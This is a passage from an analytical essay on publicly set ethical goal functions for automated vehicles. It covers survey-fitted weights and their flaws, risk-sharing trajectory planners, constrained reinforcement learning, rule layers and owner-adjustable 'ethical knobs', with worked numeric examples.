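The question of whether the sensor or the software failed arises when several companies contributed to one car. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the car, and whoever pays can try to recover money from the others. The companies have to settle this among themselves, without involving the injured person. If one supplied the cameras and another the network, they can't determine which failed by comparing the car with a human driver.

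Reed and colleagues were right that a learned driving system's lack of explanations can cause legal trouble, but it affects fewer disputes than their wording suggests. It matters most to those who have to repair the car or divide the costs. They can often use repeated tests instead of explanations, but only if the developer has kept the images, the software version and the training cases.

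## Setting the goals publicly instead of learning them

A manufacturer can justify its car's decisions more easily if somebody else set the standard beforehand. To address the three difficulties, Reed and colleagues want public bodies to set that standard as an ethical goal function. The vehicle would use the function to score its possible actions and take the highest-scoring one. Training cases would still teach the vehicle to recognise a cyclist, but the goal function would determine how much the cyclist's safety matters.

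### From consultation to car

Reed and colleagues want an international body, such as the UN's forum for road traffic safety, to define a common format for the function. National authorities (in Britain, possibly the Department for Transport) would then choose the values after consulting the public. A minister would be accountable for the result. Researchers would test candidate functions in simulations, including rare events, so that people could see the consequences before legislators voted. A car that crossed a border would switch to the other country's function. Manufacturers could still sell comfortable or sporty cars, as long as the cars stayed within the function.

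Legislators would revise the function if cars behaved in ways the community did not accept. However, Reed and colleagues expect the function to matter most in rare situations, so useful feedback from the road would come slowly, and early revisions would have to rely largely on simulations.

They also ask whether the function should apply all the time or only in emergencies. Restricting it to emergencies would require someone to define in advance which situations count, and emergencies are by definition situations nobody anticipated.

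### Augmented utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone's wellbeing. Reed and colleagues consider this too narrow and use a framework called augmented utilitarianism, which Nadisha-Marie Aliman developed with Leon Kester, one of Reed's co-authors. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) explain in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* how it draws on older theories. Virtue ethics focuses on the person who acts, deontological ethics on the action itself, and consequentialist ethics on the outcome. Augmented utilitarianism can account for all three, as well as how the people involved experience the event.

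Suppose a car breaks a pedestrian's leg. A simple utilitarian calculation counts the injury. An augmented function could also count whether the car was breaking the law, whether the pedestrian had caused the danger, and how frightening the event was. The function can score both the event as it unfolds and the final result.

Supporters of the framework call it non-normative because it leaves society to decide which features matter and how much. That is true of the empty framework, but a car needs a completed version, which is as normative as any other moral rule. Even the empty version contains an assumption, because with a single score, a large enough gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another unless the function also includes absolute limits. Someone who thinks a car may never endanger a bystander to save its passengers would insist on such a limit.

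### Choosing a speed

Reed and colleagues mention speed as something the function could decide, but they give no numbers, so all the figures in this example are invented. A car has to travel 500 metres along a street with a 30 mph limit and parked cars on both sides. A child could step out between them. The authority counts one point for each second of travel, 100 million points for a serious injury and 20 points for exceeding the limit. The cost of driving at speed $v$ is then

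$$C(v)=T(v)+10^8\,P(v)+20\,L(v)$$

where $T$ is the travel time in seconds, $P$ is the chance of seriously injuring someone, and $L$ is 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise. The lowest cost corresponds to the highest score.

| Speed | Travel time | Serious injuries per 100 million trips | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 56 s | 5 | 61 |
| 25 mph | 45 s | 10 | 55 |
| 30 mph | 37 s | 20 | 57 |
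| 35 mph | 32 s | 40 | 92 |

The car drives at 25 mph. If the authority halved the points for an injury, the car would drive at 30 mph. The weight of 100 million means a serious injury counts as much as 100 million seconds of delay, or a little over three years, spread over everyone who uses the street.

Few people would want to name such a figure, but they can't avoid it by saying that safety comes first. Reed and colleagues report that everyone in the audience at a European conference in 2021 agreed in an online poll that the AI should primarily optimise safety rather than comfort or travel time. If safety had absolute priority, the car in the example would choose 20 mph, or 10 mph if that were on the list. Anyone who lets it drive faster accepts some exchange rate between injuries and delay.

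The penalty for exceeding the limit applies even when nobody gets hurt, so a utilitarian who cares only about consequences would have trouble defending it. The size of the penalty also determines when the car may break the law. Suppose that in Amey's motorway example, keeping to the limit carries a risk worth 60 points and speeding up briefly carries a risk worth 15. The car speeds up if the penalty is 20, but if the penalty is 50 it stays within the limit and accepts the greater danger.

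The authority could add a term for people's experience, such as a penalty of 8 points for frightening people on the pavement by driving past at more than 20 mph. The total at 25 mph would rise to 63 points, and the car would slow to 20 mph, although the risk of injury at each speed had not changed.

### Estimating the weights from choices

In 2021, Reed and colleagues complained that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not supplied an ethical goal function. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues estimated one from people's choices and described it as the first of its kind. Kester and Marieke Martens worked on both papers.

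The researchers recruited 89 people through posters and announcements at a Dutch university. Of these, 78% were students, 80% were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% relied mainly on a private car. Each participant read 24 scenarios drawn from a set of 30 and chose between two actions the car could take. They could also choose neither, but did so only 3.4% of the time. After excluding two people who failed the attention checks, the researchers had 2,088 choices.

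Each action had six attributes, each with four levels. The attributes were physical harm, psychological harm, environmental harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and "fair innings". Fair innings is the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a full life, so harming a child is worse than harming someone over 80.

No scenario asked participants to weigh a severe injury or death against a minor injury or no injury. The researchers expected everyone to avoid the severe harm, which would have hidden the influence of the other attributes. They wrote this priority into the function as a fixed rule. When both actions fall into the same harm group, the function uses a multinomial logit model. The model adds up the weights of each action's levels and converts the totals into probabilities, like the preference model described earlier but with a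 third option, choosing neither.

The table gives the weights that Gros and colleagues fitted. Higher weights made an action more attractive. "Critical" scenarios involve severe injury or death. A dash means a level did not occur.

| Attribute, with its levels in order | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor, severe, death | –, –, 0.45, −0.70 | 1.09, −0.03, –, – |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe | –, –, −0.99, −1.54 | 0.02, −0.19, −0.53, −1.99 |
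| Victim's responsibility: full, partial, none, pushed into danger | 0, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | −0.23, −0.34, −0.72, −0.91 |
| Victim's age: over 80, 50–70, 20–49, child | 0, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | −0.48, −0.29, −0.63, −0.80 |
| Car's action: legal, minor, moderate, severe violation | 0, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0.02, −0.58, −0.65, −0.99 |
| Environmental harm: minimal, low, moderate, high | 0, 0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | −0.34, −0.32, −0.54, −1.00 |

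### A death and a bus lane

Some of these weights would be alarming in a real car. Suppose that, with everything else equal, the car can either severely injure someone after briefly crossing into a bus lane, which counts as a minor violation, or kill someone while obeying every rule. The injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26 and the death scores −0.70, so the function selects the death. The fixed rule does not prevent this, because severe injury and death belong to the same harm group.

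Participants almost certainly did not mean this. All of them said a car should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said the same about legality, and 21% thought a car should never consider it. The weights are also imprecise. A minor violation counts for more than a moderate one, and harming an adult under 50 counts for more than harming a child, though the margins on the two harm estimates are wide enough that their real order could be reversed. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which made it hard to separate one influence from another.

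Gros and colleagues also compare weights between the two columns. For example, they conclude that a victim's lack of responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, because −1.89 is further from zero than −0.72. But all the weights in a logit model move further from zero when people choose more consistently, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing two attributes within a column avoids this problem.

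### How good is 63.8%?

A simplified version of the model, with about 14 weights for each type of scenario, correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices on average. The result ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across five rounds of testing. The researchers left out the cases in which people chose neither action, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, not 33%.

The figure seems low partly because participants disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.29, compared with 0.71 on the same kind of scale for Sun and colleagues' three researchers. If both options were about equally popular overall, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer to a scenario roughly 65% of the time, so the model predicted a participant's choice about as well as another participant's answer would have. The highest possible accuracy for a model that gives everyone the same prediction was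 between 65% and 77%, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the scenarios.

The model was probably tested on scenarios it had already seen in training, with answers from other people. Each round held back 417 or 418 choices, and such nearly equal numbers suggest that the researchers divided the data by individual choice rather than by scenario. To find out whether the weights work as a principle for unfamiliar cases, they would have to hold back entire scenarios.

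Only 19% of participants said that the six attributes completely define the decision, 33% said they do not, and the rest answered "maybe". In their 2024 paper, Gros and colleagues had expected a large and representative sample to produce an exhaustive list of attributes.

### From certain outcomes to small risks

The function could not make the speed choice in the example above, because the outcome of each of its scenarios is certain. On that street, the most likely outcome at every speed is that nobody gets hurt, but there is a very small chance of serious injury. Several participants asked for information about uncertainty. Gros and colleagues reply that the car would account for uncertainty when estimating the attributes, but they do not explain how it would convert a one-in-ten-million chance of death into one of four harm levels.

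The car would also have to determine whether a situation is critical before choosing which weights to use. A slightly different estimate of the harm could switch it from one column of weights in the table to the other. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that this creates grey zones, and that one event can move from critical to non-critical as the car brakes. Reed and colleagues warned of much the same difficulty with a function that applies only in emergencies.

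### When the public's weights are unlawful

Participants often described weighing people by age as ethically problematic, yet age influenced their choices. Gros and colleagues write that German law prohibits it. The source they cite is about the German commission's ethics code, but Germany's Road Traffic Act has contained such a ban since 2021. It requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, if the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, not to weigh people by personal characteristics. A function with the age weights in the table would violate that requirement.

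The 2024 paper provides for this by having regulators review the public's attributes against existing law, and they could set the age weights to zero. Refitting the model without age would be riskier, because other attributes could absorb part of age's influence. In the non-critical model, the estimates for harming a child and for severe trauma were strongly correlated.

The German rule also shows that a legislature can state goals without surveying anyone or assigning a number to each value. The rule puts life above property and rules out one kind of comparison, but it leaves open how slowly a car should pass a school.

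A campus survey also falls short of the inclusive deliberation that Reed and colleagues want, because nobody asked the participants to defend their answers to someone who disagreed. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a paper on moral judgement in traffic simulations, describes a compromise that some scholars advocate, which combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgement. Experts might have noticed the problem with the bus lane, for example.

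### Sharing out the risk

Other researchers start from ethical principles instead of a survey. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner meant to distribute risk fairly among road users. They follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group that included Reed, Martens and their co-author Paula Palade.

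The planner compares many possible paths. It multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, as in Goodall's formula, but separately for each person nearby. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists the principles that the planner then combines: keeping total risk low, protecting the person who is worst off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account, and limiting the risk to any individual.

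A simplified version with only the first two principles shows how they can conflict. Let $R_i$ be the risk to person $i$, and let $w$ be the extra weight for whoever faces the greatest risk:

$$J=\sum_i R_i + w\,\max_i R_i$$

Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist closely or move further out. In this invented example, the close pass gives the cyclist a risk of 6, and an oncoming driver and the car's own passenger a risk of 1 each. Moving out gives all three a risk of 3. The close pass has the lower total risk, 8 against 9, but puts most of it on the cyclist. The car moves out if the weight $w$ is more than one third, and passes closely if it is less. A limit of 5 on any one person's risk would rule out the close pass whatever the value of $w$.

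This function works directly with small risks, so it suits ordinary driving much better than the one fitted to students' choices. It also doesn't need anyone's age. However, somebody still has to choose $w$, and the Commission's recommendations are too general to determine its value.

The risk calculation also depends on whose risk it includes. A collision that is minor for the car may be fatal for a cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises planning methods that consider only the automated vehicle's own risk, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

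### A limit on risk during training

Li and Okhrin built the idea of ethical risk into reinforcement learning. Their system receives a reward for driving well and a separate cost based on the probability and severity of collisions, including those that would harm other road users. The training program looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost below a limit:

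$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $D$ is the expected ethical cost and $\eta$ is the limit. The program raises the penalty $\lambda$ when the system exceeds the limit and lowers it when the system stays below. An authority that used this method would set a maximum risk, and training would determine how much progress the car gives up for each reduction in risk. FiveAI had asked the Law Commissions for a target of this sort. But once the risk is below the limit, training does not reduce it further unless the ordinary reward also includes safety.

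Li and Okhrin trained and tested the system on recordings of real traffic. They report that it reduced ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well. They had trained it to reduce that same kind of risk, so the result shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that people would find the driving more ethical.

The system also had considerable help in estimating the risk. A neural network predicted other vehicles' movements, but for pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the paths these people actually took in the recordings and added random noise. A car on the road would not have this information. The method also calculates a detailed collision probability only if the road users' average predicted paths overlap with the car's. As described, a child who will probably stay on the pavement adds nothing to the cost, even if she might run out.

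### Rules that no score can outweigh

A developer can also put a layer of fixed rules above a learned planner. The planner proposes several paths, a program discards those that break a rule, and the car follows the best remaining path. In the speed example, the layer would delete the row for 35 mph. This has the same effect as an infinite penalty, so the car could not speed past the lorries on Amey's motorway, however great the danger.

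In their 2024 paper, Gros and colleagues favour a hybrid system whose explicit parts include an ethical goal function. They describe the design but did not build it or measure its effect. As an example of explicit reasoning, they cite a 2023 planner by van der Ploeg and colleagues, which uses a network of facts about traffic to judge which objects are risky and then adapts its path. Its developers tested it in simulation in four situations with 309 variations, and Gros and colleagues report that it was robust and fast enough for real use. This is evidence that a planner can use explicit knowledge in real time, but it doesn't show how many violations a rule layer would prevent in a learned driver.

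The layer's effect depends on why the planner breaks rules. Suppose that without the layer, the planner would run a stop sign once in 1,000 encounters. If the camera system detected the sign every time, the layer could prevent all of these violations. But if the system missed the sign in 40% of the violations, and the layer relied on the same cameras, the car would still run one stop sign in 2,500. In that case, a separate map of stop signs would help more than a stricter rule.

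### Letting the owner decide

In 2017, Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose whose safety the car favours. An altruistic setting would protect other people first, an egoistic one would protect the passengers, and an impartial one would treat everybody equally. Insurance terms would depend on the setting.

Letting owners choose their car's goals respects differences in people's values and makes the owner responsible for the choice. Reed and colleagues reject this idea because a pedestrian could die from an owner's selfish setting, and because developers would still have to decide what each setting means in practice. They want to prevent owners from changing the goal function at all.

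Surveys give another reason for doubt. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* points out that people who adopt an autonomous vehicle are likely to have more self-serving preferences for their own car than they advocate for automated vehicles in general. This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a self-serving setting lowers the risk to a car's passengers by 1 unit and raises the risk to others by 3. Each owner gains by choosing it, but if everyone did, each person would gain 1 unit as a passenger and lose an average of 3 to other people's cars.

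Higher insurance premiums could discourage owners from choosing the egoistic setting. If the setting cost as much as the harm it caused, owners who valued safety equally would not pay 3 for a benefit of 1. But rich owners might still pay, and a pedestrian who had not agreed to the arrangement would bear the risk.

### Where the cases come back in

A public goal function reduces the need for training cases in one respect. Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 different descriptions of an action, but a function that adds up separate weights can score them all with only 18 weights. This works only if the weights for each attribute don't depend on the other attributes. But some of the Dutch participants said the victim's responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child. Gros and colleagues did not test for such interactions.

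The car still relies on learned perception and prediction to estimate the values that go into the function. Suppose the network has encountered few streets like the one in the speed example and estimates all the risks at a tenth of their true value. It then calculates a cost of 39 for driving at 30 mph and 46 for driving at 25 mph, so the car chooses 30 mph, which doubles the true chance of a serious injury. The coverage problem now affects the car's estimate of risk instead of its choice of action, and rare events are just as hard to learn there.

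Gros and colleagues fitted their weights to 2,088 judged cases, even though Reed and colleagues had ruled out learning a goal function. The two positions are compatible if humans choose the attributes, review the fitted weights and decide whether to adopt them. The remaining difference is who controls the learning. The 2024 paper acknowledges that a deep learning system already has a goal function, the formula that its training minimises.

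The function improves explanations most clearly when the car calculates the scores while driving and uses them to select its path. A manufacturer can then show which options the car compared and why it chose one over the others. If developers use the function only during training, as Li and Okhrin do with their risk cost, the trained network can drive without calculating it. An investigator could still score the car's action afterwards, but the score would not explain what the network did.

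Even a score that really determined the action can justify it only if the inputs were right. In the example of the underestimated risks, the manufacturer could produce an arithmetically correct calculation favouring 30 mph. The investigator would then have to ask why the network estimated the chance of injury at 2 in 100 million instead of 20 in 100 million. This question is narrower than why the car drove at 30 mph, but the answer may be just as hard to find in the network.

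### Weights that people can dispute

Defenders of the approach can accept all this and reply that public weights are at least open to inspection. The published table supports them, since anyone can find the problem with the bus lane by adding two pairs of numbers, object to it, and propose a different weight for minor violations. If a neural network had learned the same preference from the same 2,088 choices, nobody could have found it by inspecting the network's weights, and testers would have discovered it only by trying a similar case. A regulator can also change a public weight for every manufacturer at once, without assembling new cases and hoping that each network learns the intended lesson.

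The reply does not cover the risk estimates, which are the manufacturers' own. An authority could open these to dispute too by requiring manufacturers to publish them and comparing them with actual outcomes. In the example, 100 million trips at 30 mph would cause about 20 serious injuries instead of the predicted 2, far too many to attribute to chance. By then about 20 people would have been hurt, so the authority would do better to compare predicted and actual near misses, which are much more frequent.
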